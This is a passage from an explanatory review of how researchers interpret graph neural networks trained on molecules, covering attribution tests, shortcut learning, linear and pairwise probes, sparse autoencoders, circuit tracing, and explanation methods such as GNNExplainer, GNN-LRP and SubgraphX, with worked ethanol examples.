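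| fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The test scores are almost perfect throughout, but the attribution scores fall as the rules get more complicated. This could mean that the networks had learned the wrong rule or the attribution method was at fault. To find out, McCloskey and colleagues altered the atoms that had received credit they shouldn't have. One molecule satisfied the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", and the network gave it a binding probability of 0.97, but much of the credit went to other ring atoms. When they changed those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine, the score fell to 0.20, although the new molecule still satisfied the rule. For the last rule in the table, changing a carbonyl's double bond to a single bond lowered another molecule's score from 0.97 to 0.018, although the rule still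 held.

Attribution made such failures easy to find, even uncommon ones. The researchers inspected only a few molecules by hand and found at least one failure for every rule without a high attribution AUC. These failures may be rare, since for most rules the AUROC was only slightly lower on a test set about 5,000 times larger, which the researchers built by making up to two small edits to each test molecule.

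A more realistic case used one hypothesis about what makes molecules bind to ADRB2, a protein that responds to adrenaline. The rule required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged amine. The network's test AUROC was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was 0.11, far worse than chance, and only the charged amine consistently received credit. A molecule altered to violate the rule still scored 0.995.

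These experiments show that a model can reach near-perfect test accuracy while relying on the wrong substructure. McCloskey and colleagues attribute the error to correlations in the data, where some fragments tend to accompany the groups in the rule. They didn't examine the embeddings, so the experiments don't show that overlapping directions caused the error.

### Shortcuts in recent graph networks

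A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) used random graphs whose class depended on which of two small tree-shaped patterns they contained. As a shortcut, they added a node to each training graph, purple for one class and cyan for the other. On test graphs without these nodes, four kinds of network, including GIN, scored between 50.9% and 60.4%, where guessing gives 50%.

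The researchers then marked which nodes should matter and penalised the networks for being sensitive to the others. Accuracy rose to between 70.5% and 74.3%, but it varied by around 20 percentage points between runs. The shortcut was also unusually easy to learn, because its colour had an input value of 100 where ordinary colours had 1. The shortcut was a single coloured node, which is easier to detect than a ring or a functional group.

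In *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study larger patterns, such as cycles, grids and house shapes, in networks that classify nodes. They relabelled nodes to differ from their neighbours and retrained the networks. In graphs made of trees and cycles, GCN's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 54.5% as the share of edges joining different classes rose from about 10% to 50%. An attribution method still highlighted the cycle when the network misclassified a node in it. They conclude that the cycle had become a misleading shortcut. But all the nodes had identical input features, so relabelling could give different classes to nodes that message passing can't tell apart, which would lower accuracy even without a shortcut.

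*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) describes the Spurious-Motif benchmark, which isolates the effect better. Every graph combines a motif, which determines the label, with a larger base structure. The base type is correlated with the motif in the training set but independent of it in the test set, so a model that relies on the base loses accuracy in the test.

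A suspected shortcut is much easier to check for when it is a named input. In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) added a binary feature to the nodes of citation, web and other networks, set to 1 for 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the rest. They trained GCN and GAT networks and ranked all the input features by their average attribution for that class. The planted feature came first in 9 of 11 tests and in the top three in the other two. A dense embedding therefore doesn't prevent every kind of check. But the planted feature had its own column in the input, while a six-membered ring is spread over the labels and connections of six atoms.

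### Correlated features mislead explicit models too

In *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, Sundar and Colwell (2020) ran a similar experiment on models that use molecular fragments directly. The inputs were fingerprints, lists of 2,048 yes-or-no entries that record which fragments a molecule contains. They used four rules, each requiring three groups, and for each rule trained simple models, such as logistic regression, on 600 molecules that satisfied it and 600 that didn't.

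Many models again had very high test scores and poor attributions. When the rule required a benzene ring, an alkyne and a hydroxyl group, models also assigned importance to ethers, which often occur alongside benzene rings and alkynes in the database. Benzene was not among the 20 features most correlated with the label. Adding non-binding molecules with two of the three groups improved attribution to the relevant atoms, but the models still assigned importance to irrelevant ones.

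These models made the same kind of mistake without a learned embedding, so separate features don't prevent shortcuts. Fingerprints don't separate substructures perfectly, however, because several fragments can share an entry. Overlap plausibly makes shortcuts harder to find, but none of these studies tests this by comparing how easily people find the same shortcut in a count-based model and in a dense network.

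The factor of 5.3 also applies to explicit features. If two substructure counts, such as those of nested paths, have a correlation of 0.9 across the training molecules, the variance of each weight in an ordinary linear regression is 5.3 times what it would be if the counts were uncorrelated. The user still knows exactly how many copies of each substructure a molecule has, and can reduce the uncertainty in the weights by adding training molecules that contain one substructure without the other.

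## Can substructures be read back out of the embeddings?

The most direct way to look for a substructure, such as a ketone, in a dense embedding is to check whether a simple model can predict its presence from the embedding. Researchers can also search without choosing candidate substructures first, by examining single neurons, reconstructing embeddings from a few learned features, or tracing the connections behind an output.

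### Three kinds of probe

In *Probing Graph Representations*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023) use three kinds of probe to look for properties in molecule embeddings that are already known or that chemistry software can compute.

A linear probe scores high when a flat boundary in the embedding space largely separates molecules with the substructure from those without it. A low score may mean that the information is missing, or that the network stores it in a form that no weighted sum can extract, as with the digit codes.

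A more flexible probe could decode such forms, but it could also memorise accidental patterns in the probing data. Mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from knowing another, has a different problem. Processing can never increase it, so an embedding never has more of it than the original graph. By this measure, a network could never make a substructure easier to find. Bayesian mutual information instead describes an observer who has seen a limited number of examples:

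I(Z; P) = H(P) − H(P | Z).

H(P) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the embedding. H(P | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after applying a linear predictor, fitted to those examples, to the embedding. If the property is containing a ketone and half the molecules have one, H(P) is 1 bit, and a predictor that leaves 0.4 bits of uncertainty has extracted 0.6 bits. Repeating the measurement with more examples shows how quickly the extracted information grows.

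A pairwise probe compares the embeddings of two versions of one molecule. To study nitro groups, Akhondzadeh and colleagues replace the group with hydrogen in molecules that contain it, then subtract the new embedding from the original. If the network represents nitro groups along one direction, these difference vectors point roughly the same way. Their average is an encoding direction, whereas the ring probes of Pertl and colleagues gave only readout directions.

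### What the probes found in molecules

Akhondzadeh and colleagues probed six architectures trained on PCQM4Mv2, a large dataset, to predict a molecule's HOMO–LUMO gap, an electronic energy difference. Two of them, GCN and GIN, pass messages along bonds. The other four are graph transformers, which let every atom exchange information with every other atom and also use information about the graph's structure.

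The researchers trained the probes on 100,000 molecules and tested them on 20,000 others. The probes predicted ten yes-or-no properties, including whether a molecule contains an aromatic ring, a ketone or a methoxy group (–OCH₃). The researchers also ran the same probes on two representations that need no training: the sum of all atoms' input features, and Morgan fingerprints, which record the fragments around each atom. The table gives the average AUROC over the ten properties.

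| Representation | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan fingerprints | – | 0.754 |
| Summed input features | – | 0.844 |
| GIN | 0.799 | 0.897 |
| GCN | 0.925 | 0.905 |
| Graphormer (transformer) | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| GraphGPS (transformer) | 0.971 | 0.981 |
| TokenGT (transformer) | 0.993 | 0.963 |
| GRPE (transformer) | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Benzene and aromatic carbocycles have identical scores for every trained model and both baselines, so the ten properties probably amount to nine.

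A high score for rings doesn't show that message passing detected them, because the input features already include whether each atom is in a ring. The sum of the input features alone predicts aromatic rings with an AUROC of 0.972. GIN scored 0.961 on aromatic rings but only 0.626 on methoxy groups. The limits of the 1-WL test can't explain the methoxy score, because a few rounds of message passing are enough to register an oxygen between an end carbon and another atom.

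Probe performance also depends on which layer the embedding comes from. In GCN and GraphGPS, the probes did much better after one layer than on the input features, held steady through the middle layers, and slowly got worse in the last ones. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialise in the original task.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced this loss. In GINs trained on Molhiv, a smaller dataset with one label per molecule, skip connections raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.95. Joining the outputs of all layers for the readout, as Xu and colleagues' GIN does, raised it to 0.94. GCNs improved less, from 0.90 to 0.93 with skip connections and to 0.94 with joined outputs.

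The nitro test gave a cleaner result. For each pair of molecules, the researchers subtracted the midpoint of the two embeddings from each. They computed the first principal component, the direction along which the centred embeddings vary most. In both GCN and GraphGPS, this component separated molecules with a nitro group from their counterparts and accounted for more than half of the variation.

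Centring makes the task easier than ordinary prediction. Suppose that adding a nitro group changes one coordinate from 4 to 5 in one molecule and from 8 to 9 in another. After centring, both pairs have the values −0.5 and 0.5, and a threshold of zero separates them. Without centring, no threshold separates 5 and 9 from 4 and 8. But the nitro result doesn't depend on centring, because a linear probe that didn't use the pairing reached an AUROC of 0.99 in both networks.

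A nitro group also adds three heavy atoms, so part of the direction may represent molecular size or oxygen content. In a related experiment on odours, Akhondzadeh and colleagues subtracted the average effect of removing any group. The same correction would make the nitro test more specific.

### Why did the trained GIN score so low?

GIN is more expressive than GCN in theory, but probes on the trained GIN did worse than probes on GCN, the summed inputs and an untrained GIN. This may be due to a problem with the probes.

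Akhondzadeh and colleagues also used linear regression to predict properties of a molecule's three-dimensional shape. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. GIN's R² was −192 for the radius of gyration, a measure of how spread out a molecule is, and −278 for a moment of inertia. The second value means the typical error was about 17 times the property's standard deviation. Missing information alone can't cause this, since a probe can predict the average without any information about the molecule.

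Linear regression may have failed partly because the embeddings were poorly scaled. Akhondzadeh and colleagues standardised them for logistic regression, giving every coordinate the same mean and spread, but mention no such step for linear regression. Unequal scales alone wouldn't change the predictions of ordinary least squares, so there must be a further cause, such as nearly redundant coordinates or a few test molecules with extreme embeddings. GIN's repeated sums could produce such extremes. In the linear example with cyclohexane, the total tripled with every layer, and it grows faster for more heavily branched molecules.

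The probes for atom counts also look unreliable. On the summed input features, they reached an R² of only 0.033 for the number of carbons, while the shape probe reached 0.827 for the radius of gyration. Features that predict a molecule's extent so well should also help predict its number of carbons.

The substructure scores are less vulnerable to outliers, because AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the molecules, and a few extreme predictions hardly change the ranking. Outliers could still do harm during standardisation, because they inflate a coordinate's standard deviation and so shrink the differences among ordinary molecules. A probe that penalises large weights may then miss those differences.

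The other explanation is that training made the substructures less readable. The untrained GIN's 0.897 shows that the architecture can carry them to the final embedding even with random weights. Predicting a single energy gap may give the network little reason to keep them there. GIN's scores after training on other datasets support this idea:

| Training data for GIN | Labels per molecule | Average AUROC |
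|---|---|---|
| Molhiv | 1 | 0.749 |
| Molpcba, reduced to the size of Molhiv | 128 | 0.947 |
| Molpcba, all molecules | 128 | 0.963 |

With the same number of molecules, substructures were far easier to read from the embeddings for the dataset with 128 labels. On the full dataset, GIN came close to GCN's 0.975. The gain from skip connections also fits this account, because these connections carry information from early layers past later layers that might discard it.

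Skip connections could also keep the embeddings in a range that suits the probe, so a probe failure remains possible. On the Bayesian measure, GIN did surprisingly well with 100 or 1,000 examples, then levelled off while the other models kept improving. Either explanation could produce that plateau, so the measure doesn't decide between them. But the low score isn't a fixed property of GIN, because the same architecture reached 0.95 or more under other conditions.

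### How GIN can overlap least and still be hard to read

In the ring experiments of Pertl and colleagues, GIN's directions overlapped least even though its probe scores were poor. These results are compatible because the angle between two directions doesn't depend on how strong the signal along each one is. Pertl and colleagues measured the angle for any probe with an AUROC of at least 0.60, so a weakly readable concept counted as much as a perfectly readable one.

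For example, suppose two substructures each move the embedding by one unit, and the rest of the molecule adds normally distributed noise of equal strength in every direction. If the two directions are perpendicular and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.84, a linear probe reads each substructure with an AUROC of 0.80, about GIN's average. If the directions have a cosine of 0.9, the part of each shift perpendicular to the other has a length of only 0.44. But if the noise also falls to a standard deviation of 0.2, the probe reaches 0.94, slightly above GCN's average, so the substructures are easier to read despite their heavy overlap.

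The two experiments also differed in how much the prediction task favored separate representations of substructures. The labels in the ring data depended on which rings a graph contained, but a network can predict an energy gap without representing every functional group separately.

GIN doesn't keep features apart in every setting either. In the chains with 16 node types, Pertl and colleagues found that its MLP tended to map many types to shared directions, with small differences between them. The readout later separated them by sign and size.

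A possible explanation for all these results is that the MLP lets GIN rearrange information more freely than GCN can. Training could then separate substructures when the labels depend on them and merge or drop them when they don't. Testing this would require measuring both overlap and readability in the same trained networks.

### Single atoms can be easier to read than molecules

The substructure probes so far used one vector for a whole molecule. In *Global geometry of chemical graph neural network representations*, El-Samman, Husain and colleagues (2024) studied the vectors of single atoms in SchNet, a message-passing network that takes 3D atomic positions as input. They collected the oxygen atoms from 10,000 test molecules and labelled each by its functional group. A linear classifier assigned the atoms to their groups with an error below 0.0005, and about 5 of the 128 dimensions carried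 most of the relevant information.

SchNet's design favours this result. It predicts energy by summing a contribution from each atom, so distinguishing an alcohol's oxygen from an ether's directly helps the prediction. The classifier also only has to assign one group to each atom, whereas a molecule's embedding may combine several groups and several copies of each.

### A readable substructure may be unused

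Probe scores don't show that a network learned anything about a substructure. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that untrained networks scored at least as high as trained ones for four of the six architectures they tested.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2026) tested this with a larger set of controls. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam studied SynFlowNet, a graph transformer that builds new molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients, and probed its 256-entry embeddings of 32,054 molecules for 11 properties. A linear probe predicted molecular size with an R² of 0.996 and the presence of halogens with an AUROC of 1.000. When they shuffled the labels, AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.52, so the probes weren't simply memorising.

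But training had added almost nothing, since an untrained network with the same architecture came within 0.036 R² of the trained one on every property. For drug-likeness, the score that SynFlowNet had learned to maximise, R² was 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. Simple counts and fingerprints from chemistry software, which use no network, were also competitive, and they beat the embedding by 0.202 R² for molecular flexibility.

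The comparison used only one set of random weights. Training had clearly changed the network, since only the trained version could generate high-scoring molecules, but the probes didn't detect that change.

A trained network may not use a substructure that a probe can read from its embeddings. Akhondzadeh and colleagues cite work on language models that encode linguistic properties they don't need for their task. If the predictor is linear, multiplying its weights by the direction that encodes the substructure shows whether it uses that substructure. If the predictor is nonlinear, researchers have to change the embedding and see whether the prediction changes, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues left to future work.

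### Searching for concepts in single neurons

Xuanyuan and colleagues searched for a logical description of the nodes that activate each neuron in a network's last message-passing layer. The search starts from simple properties, such as "is a nitrogen" or "is next to an oxygen", and combines them with "and", "or" and "not". At each step it keeps the ten best descriptions and extends each by one property.

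The score is higher when the described nodes overlap more with the active ones. Suppose a description picks out the three atoms of a nitro group, and a neuron has an activation of 2 on each of them and 1 on a neighbouring carbon. Four atoms are described or active, and three of them are both, which gives 3/4. The nitro group accounts for 6 of the 7 units of activation, which gives 6/7. The score is the product of the two fractions, 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match.

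In a three-layer GIN trained on MUTAG, the search found neurons that responded to nitro groups, to carbon rings, and to atoms in neither. The researchers recommend reading each neuron's contribution from its weight when the network ends in a single linear layer. The contribution is then the neuron's pooled activation times its weight, so a user gets a list of described features and their contributions. This is close to what the group-count model for boiling points provides, but the list is less precise in several ways:

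- **Incomplete descriptions.** Most neurons in the MUTAG networks scored around 0.5, including the most important ones.
- **Duplicates.** At least three neurons responded to nitro groups under slightly different conditions, so the group's contribution was spread over several rows. Switching off a single neuron was also a poor test of its importance.
- **Ambiguous names.** MUTAG consists of aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, in which most carbons lie in rings. A neuron that responds to carbons next to other carbons could look like a ring detector there.

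Longer training made the neurons harder to describe. MUTAG networks trained for 100 and 400 epochs had the same test accuracy, but the descriptions fitted neurons in the 100-epoch networks much better. In ten-layer networks, the descriptions also fitted less well in deeper layers.

A neuron's contribution can be hard to interpret even when its description is perfect. In a network that classified film collaborations by genre, many neurons had perfect descriptions (a score of 1) that mentioned only a node's number of neighbours. One neuron responded to nodes with at most seven neighbours and was evidence for action films, while another responded to nodes with at most five and was evidence for romance. A node with four neighbours activates both, so its effect on the prediction depends on the relative size of the two opposing contributions.

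### Sparse autoencoders on graph networks

A feature may lie along a direction that no single neuron matches. A sparse autoencoder can look for such directions. It rebuilds each embedding z as

z ≈ Wα + b, where the columns of W are the learned directions and only a few entries of α are non-zero.

The non-zero entries mark the features present in that embedding, but someone still has to work out what each feature represents.

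The largest test on a message-passing network used GraphCast, a weather model with 40,962 nodes around the globe, 16 layers and 512 entries per node. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* trained an autoencoder to rebuild each node's eighth-layer embedding from at most 32 of 4,096 features. The feature that best identified nodes inside tropical cyclones, about one node in 10,000, had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

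They also tested whether GraphCast uses this feature. During a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, they multiplied the feature's activation by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step. They left the other features unchanged, along with the part of the embedding that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. Larger factors produced stronger storms. The largest caused an unphysical runaway storm, but the other forecasts kept roughly the usual track. A probe alone can't provide this kind of evidence because it doesn't change the network's predictions.

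An untrained GraphCast served as a control. Its features also picked up daily and yearly cycles from the weather data, but in a visual comparison they mostly marked fixed regions of the globe. Some features of the trained network traced GraphCast's own grid, where some nodes have more and longer links than others, so these features reflect the model's construction rather than the weather.

GraphCast's success may not carry over to molecules. Its graph never changes, so a feature can describe the weather at a place without representing any pattern of links. GraphCast also has no readout that merges all the nodes into one vector.

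As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a sparse autoencoder for a GIN or GINE trained on molecules. The closest case is again SynFlowNet, whose embeddings A S and colleagues reconstructed from 1,024 features, with an average of 64 active per molecule. To interpret a feature, they compared the 30 molecules that activated it most with 30 that didn't activate it.

Separate features responded to fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine. Each halogen was present in all 30 of its feature's top molecules and in at most 17% of the inactive ones. Another feature had boron in 27 of its top 30 molecules and in none of the inactive ones. Only 92 molecules in the whole collection contain boron, and the comparison doesn't show how the feature responds to the other 65. One feature marked the absence of a benzene ring, which none of its top molecules had.

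A S and colleagues then set single features to zero, rebuilt the embedding, and applied the same probes again. For the clearest features, the probe for the intended property worsened about 8 to 23 times as much as the other probes did on average. In one case, its R² fell by 1.67, which implies an average change of about 0.07 for the other properties. Removing a feature therefore mainly affected the intended property, but also affected others slightly. The researchers didn't run the generator with a feature removed, so the test shows an effect on the probes but not on what the network generates. They also didn't train an autoencoder on the untrained network, where the halogen detectors might also appear because the input already identifies each element.

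Models trained on molecules written as text have produced some cleaner detectors. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* reports a nitrate feature with a perfect F1 score. But a nitrate group usually appears in such text as a short, recognisable string of characters, which may make it easier to isolate than in a graph.

Representing molecules as text also produces features specific to the text. In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) found many early-layer features that tracked a character's position in the string. Features for whole substructures didn't clearly become more common in later layers. The model seemed to represent amides and carboxylic acids with shared features for pairs of atoms, such as a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen. Getting one feature per functional group would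 require combining these.

### Do the same features appear again?

A list of features is less useful if it changes whenever someone retrains the autoencoder. A S and colleagues trained theirs from several random starting points on the same SynFlowNet embeddings and matched each feature with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random directions, which scored that high because each was matched with the closest of 1,024 candidates. Only 2.71% of the features, about 28, had a match above 0.5. Yet the autoencoders from all the runs reconstructed the embeddings with an error of only about 0.15% of the variance.

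The same gap appears in language models. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of data and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). Reconstruction was close to the reference with far less data. But in one language model, only 2% of the features had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

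More data might therefore help for molecules, since SynFlowNet's autoencoder had only about 32,000 embeddings, but the two settings differ too much for a firm prediction. More data can't help if several sets of directions rebuild the embeddings equally well. Ghosh and colleagues' proof that features will match in the long run assumes that only one set is best.

Earlier work that they review found that the unstable features carried little of the signal needed for reconstruction or prediction, and that these features clustered in small subspaces that did reappear across runs. A user might then be able to trust a group of features without trusting each one separately.

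Nested substructures could also cause feature absorption, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as other features partly taking over a concept that should have its own. For example, the labelled path carbon–carbon–carbon–oxygen contains two shorter paths that end at the same oxygen. Representing all three paths with one feature is sparser than using three features, so the feature for carbon–oxygen may not activate whenever the longest path is present. Nobody seems to have tested for this in molecular graph networks.

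### Tracing the circuit behind an output

A circuit is a small part of a network that can reproduce a particular behaviour by itself. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) searches for circuits in graph networks at the level of single neurons and the connections between them. It runs the network on a graph and on a corrupted copy with different features, then estimates how much each connection contributes to the difference in output. A connection's score is the change in the sending neuron's activation times the gradient of the loss at the receiving neuron, averaged over nodes and graphs. The method then builds complete paths from input to output, starting from the highest-scoring connections.

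The first test used a two-layer network that computes shortest paths by taking minimums over neighbours instead of sums. Its training penalised the absolute size of the weights, which pushes most of them towards zero. With only 10 of its 18,240 connections, the network had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. Removing those 10 raised the loss above 21,000. They carried out two steps of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

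A second network also had to predict whether a path from the starting node reaches each node. Its circuit showed that it computed this answer from the distance alone:

reachability score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × (internal distance value).

A reachable node with an internal distance above about 9 would therefore count as unreachable. The full network had scored 100% on the test graphs, so this shortcut did not show up in its accuracy. The method produced an explicit formula for how one quantity affects the prediction, which users of dense networks usually lack.

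The result was harder to read in a two-layer GINE that used maximums instead of sums and learned seven graph algorithms at once. Each task's circuit, built around its 500 highest-scoring connections, contained less than 1% of the network's 99,712 connections. Tasks that use edge weights shared many of their connections, as did three tasks related to depth-first search. Circuits of this size show which tasks share parts of the network, but they don't reduce to a short formula. The network also learned some tasks poorly, and its test accuracy on depth-first search was 36%.

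Applying the method to molecules would require a suitable corrupted copy for each substructure. For a nitro group, researchers could change the element labels of its atoms. A ring is harder to corrupt because it is a pattern of bonds, and He and colleagues keep all edges in place so they can compare the original and corrupted graphs node by node and edge by edge. Finding the circuit for a six-membered ring would require a corruption that breaks the ring but still lets researchers match the two graphs.

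## Can attribution methods show which substructure drove a prediction?

Attribution methods score the nodes, edges, walks or subgraphs of one input graph by how much each contributed to one prediction. This avoids having to interpret the embedding's unnamed coordinates, because the atoms and bonds in the input are already identified. If a network classifies a molecule as toxic, for example, a chemist can look at a drawing of the molecule with the high-scoring atoms highlighted and check whether they form a nitro group.

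In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such explanations post-hoc because a separate method produces them after the model is finished, whereas some networks produce an explanation with every prediction. They write that post-hoc methods struggle to capture how the model processed its input. This difficulty appears even in a network small enough to check by hand.

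### A small network to explain

Ethanol has three heavy atoms, C–C–O. As before, carbon starts as (1,0) and oxygen as (0,1), and in each of two layers every atom adds its neighbours' vectors to its own. Each atom's final vector (c, o) then goes through the unit ReLU(2o − c), and the readout sums the results.

| Atom | Vector after two layers | 2o − c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon | (4,1) | −2 | 0 |
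| Second carbon | (5,2) | −1 | 0 |
| Oxygen | (3,2) | 1 | 1 |
| **Whole molecule** | | | **1** |

Suppose a higher score means higher confidence in the class "alcohol". An explanation has to attribute this molecule's score of 1 to its parts.

### GNNExplainer: learning a mask

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small subgraph G_S and a few node features X_S that are enough to produce the prediction Y. They maximise the mutual information

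MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S, X_S).

The first term is fixed because the network is already trained. The method therefore minimises the second term, the uncertainty that remains when the network receives only the subgraph and the chosen features. A graph has far too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer lets each edge be partly present:

1. Give every edge a mask value between 0 and 1, and multiply its entry in the adjacency matrix by that value.
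2. Run the network on the masked graph and compute the negative logarithm of the probability of the original prediction.
3. Add a penalty for large masks and another for values that are far from both 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the mask by gradient descent, repeat, and finally discard the edges with low values.

A second mask covers the node features. Multiplying a feature by zero has no effect if its value is already zero, even when that zero matters to the prediction. GNNExplainer therefore replaces masked features with values drawn from the data.

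In ethanol, weakening the carbon–carbon bond raises the score steadily from 1 to 4. Removing the carbon–oxygen bond as well would lower it to 2. Without a strong size penalty, the mask therefore drops the carbon–carbon bond and keeps the carbon–oxygen bond. This explanation is sensible, but it scores 4, while the whole molecule scored 1. The mask shows what is enough for the prediction but leaves out the first carbon, which lowered the score.

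Ying and colleagues report that the method found carbon rings, NH₂ groups and NO₂ groups in molecules from a mutagenicity dataset. They call the dataset MUTAG, but it has 4,337 molecules and is not the 188-compound set of the same name. They note that an explanation for a whole graph can consist of disconnected pieces, and suggest keeping the largest piece when one expects a functional group.

### GNN-LRP: dividing the score among walks

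GNN-LRP, the method of Schnake and colleagues, can also give negative scores. It is based on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the units of the layer below, in proportion to each unit's activation times its weight, then divides each share the same way until it reaches the input. GNN-LRP records which atom each share passes through in each layer, so every final share belongs to a walk, or sequence of atoms. A walk can stay at the same atom between layers because atoms can pass information to themselves.

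In the example, the ReLU is off for both carbons, so only the five walks that end at the oxygen contribute. A walk that starts at a carbon contributes −1 and one that starts at the oxygen contributes 2, because those are the weights in 2o − c.

| Walk | Basic rule (γ = 0) | Rule with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| first carbon → second carbon → oxygen | −1 | −0.2 |
| second carbon → second carbon → oxygen | −1 | −0.2 |
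| second carbon → oxygen → oxygen | −1 | −0.2 |
| oxygen → second carbon → oxygen | 2 | 0.8 |
| oxygen → oxygen → oxygen | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Sum** | **1** | **1** |

The second and third walks use the same atoms and the same bond, but the message crosses the bond in the second layer in one walk and in the first layer in the other. Scores for atoms or bonds can't show this difference. Walk scores can also be added up to give simpler explanations. Under the basic rule, the walks within the carbon–oxygen pair total 2, and the walk from the first carbon adds −1.

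The last column shows that the division is partly a choice. The parameter γ replaces each weight w with w + γ·max(0, w) when dividing the score, which favours positive contributions. With γ = 1, the weights 2 and −1 become 4 and −1, which are then divided by their total over the five walks, 4 + 4 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 5. Schnake and colleagues introduce γ because the basic rule, which amounts to multiplying gradients by inputs, gives noisy results in deep networks. Both columns add up to the prediction, so the sum can't determine which is right.

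*Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) defines a walk in a network with L layers as a sequence of L + 1 nodes, one for the input and one for each layer. With two layers, ethanol's three non-hydrogen atoms allow 27 such sequences, and in 17 of them every step follows a bond or stays on the same atom. The number of these walks rises to 41 with three layers and 99 with four. In cyclohexane every step has three options, so the number triples with each layer, from 54 with two layers to 1,458 with five.

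The original method needs a separate pass through the network for every walk. Schnake and colleagues suggest grouping atoms first and examining only the important groups in detail, or abandoning a walk once its score becomes small. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) passes the largest scores from layer to layer instead of listing every walk, which finds the most relevant walks in polynomial rather than exponential time. The search is exact for walks through single neurons and approximate for walks through whole nodes. A related method passes sums instead of maximums, which gives the total score for all walks within a subgraph. That total is closer to what a chemist wants, but someone still has to choose the subgraph.

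### SubgraphX: treating a group as one player

SubgraphX, from Yuan, Yu and colleagues' *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), searches for the subgraph directly. It starts from the whole graph and removes one node at a time, keeping the largest connected piece. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which removals to explore, spending more effort on branches that have scored well so far. When a piece is small enough, the search records it, and the best-scoring piece becomes the explanation.

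The score is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The candidate subgraph G counts as one player, and every atom outside it is another. If P is the set of players and f the network's output, then

φ(G) = Σ |S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! · ( f(S ∪ {G}) − f(S) ), where the sum runs over all sets S of other players.

Each term is the change in output when G joins the players in S. The factor in front makes the result an average over all orders in which the players could join. SubgraphX leaves an atom out by setting its features to zero while keeping it in the graph.

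Suppose the carbon–oxygen pair in ethanol is one player and the first carbon is the other. The pair raises the score from 0 to 3 if it joins first and from 0 to 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 2. The first carbon gets −1. The basic walk rule gave the same values, but this agreement depends on how we define the players. If all three atoms are separate players, the oxygen gets 5 and the second carbon gets −2.5, so the pair's total is 2.5.

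The exact calculation takes too long for real molecules, so Yuan and colleagues sample 100 sets of players and include only atoms close enough to exchange messages with the subgraph. On 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, this took 78 seconds per molecule, compared with more than ten hours for the full calculation and 16 seconds for GNNExplainer. Removing the atoms SubgraphX selected lowered the predicted probability by 0.55, while removing those GNNExplainer selected lowered it by 0.19. SubgraphX has an advantage in this test because it selects subgraphs by how the output changes when they are present or absent.

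Yuan and colleagues also applied SubgraphX to a GIN trained on the small MUTAG dataset. SubgraphX highlighted carbon rings in two molecules that the network correctly classified as mutagenic. Yuan and colleagues count this as a success because chemists associate such rings with mutagenicity. But the non-mutagenic molecules in the dataset have rings too, so the match with chemical knowledge doesn't show that the network used the rings to tell the two classes apart.

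### How well do explanations match a planted pattern?

Researchers can check explanations more strictly if they know in advance which part of a graph determines its label. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei et al., 2020) points out that getting this knowledge for images and text usually requires expensive and unreliable human judgement. For graphs, a program can plant a pattern and compute the label from it.

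Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, built the graph generator ShapeGGen to test explanation methods. Its standard graph has over 10,000 nodes and many copies of a five-node "house", a square with a triangle on top. A node's label depends on whether one or two houses touch its immediate neighbourhood. The correct explanation for a node is the set of house nodes within the network's reach. The researchers trained three-layer networks, applied eight explanation methods, and kept the top 25% of nodes from each explanation.

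Accuracy here is the Jaccard index, which is the number of nodes in both the explanation and the correct answer divided by the number of nodes in either. If an explanation has six nodes and includes four of the five nodes in a house, the index is 4/7, or 0.57. If several answers are valid, the explanation's score is its index with the closest one.

Unfaithfulness compares the network's predicted probabilities with and without the nodes outside the explanation. It is 1 − exp(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. Instability measures how much an explanation changes when the graph changes slightly but the network's behaviour doesn't.

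| Method | Accuracy (higher is better) | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.745 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.222 | 0.452 | 0.263 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.217 |
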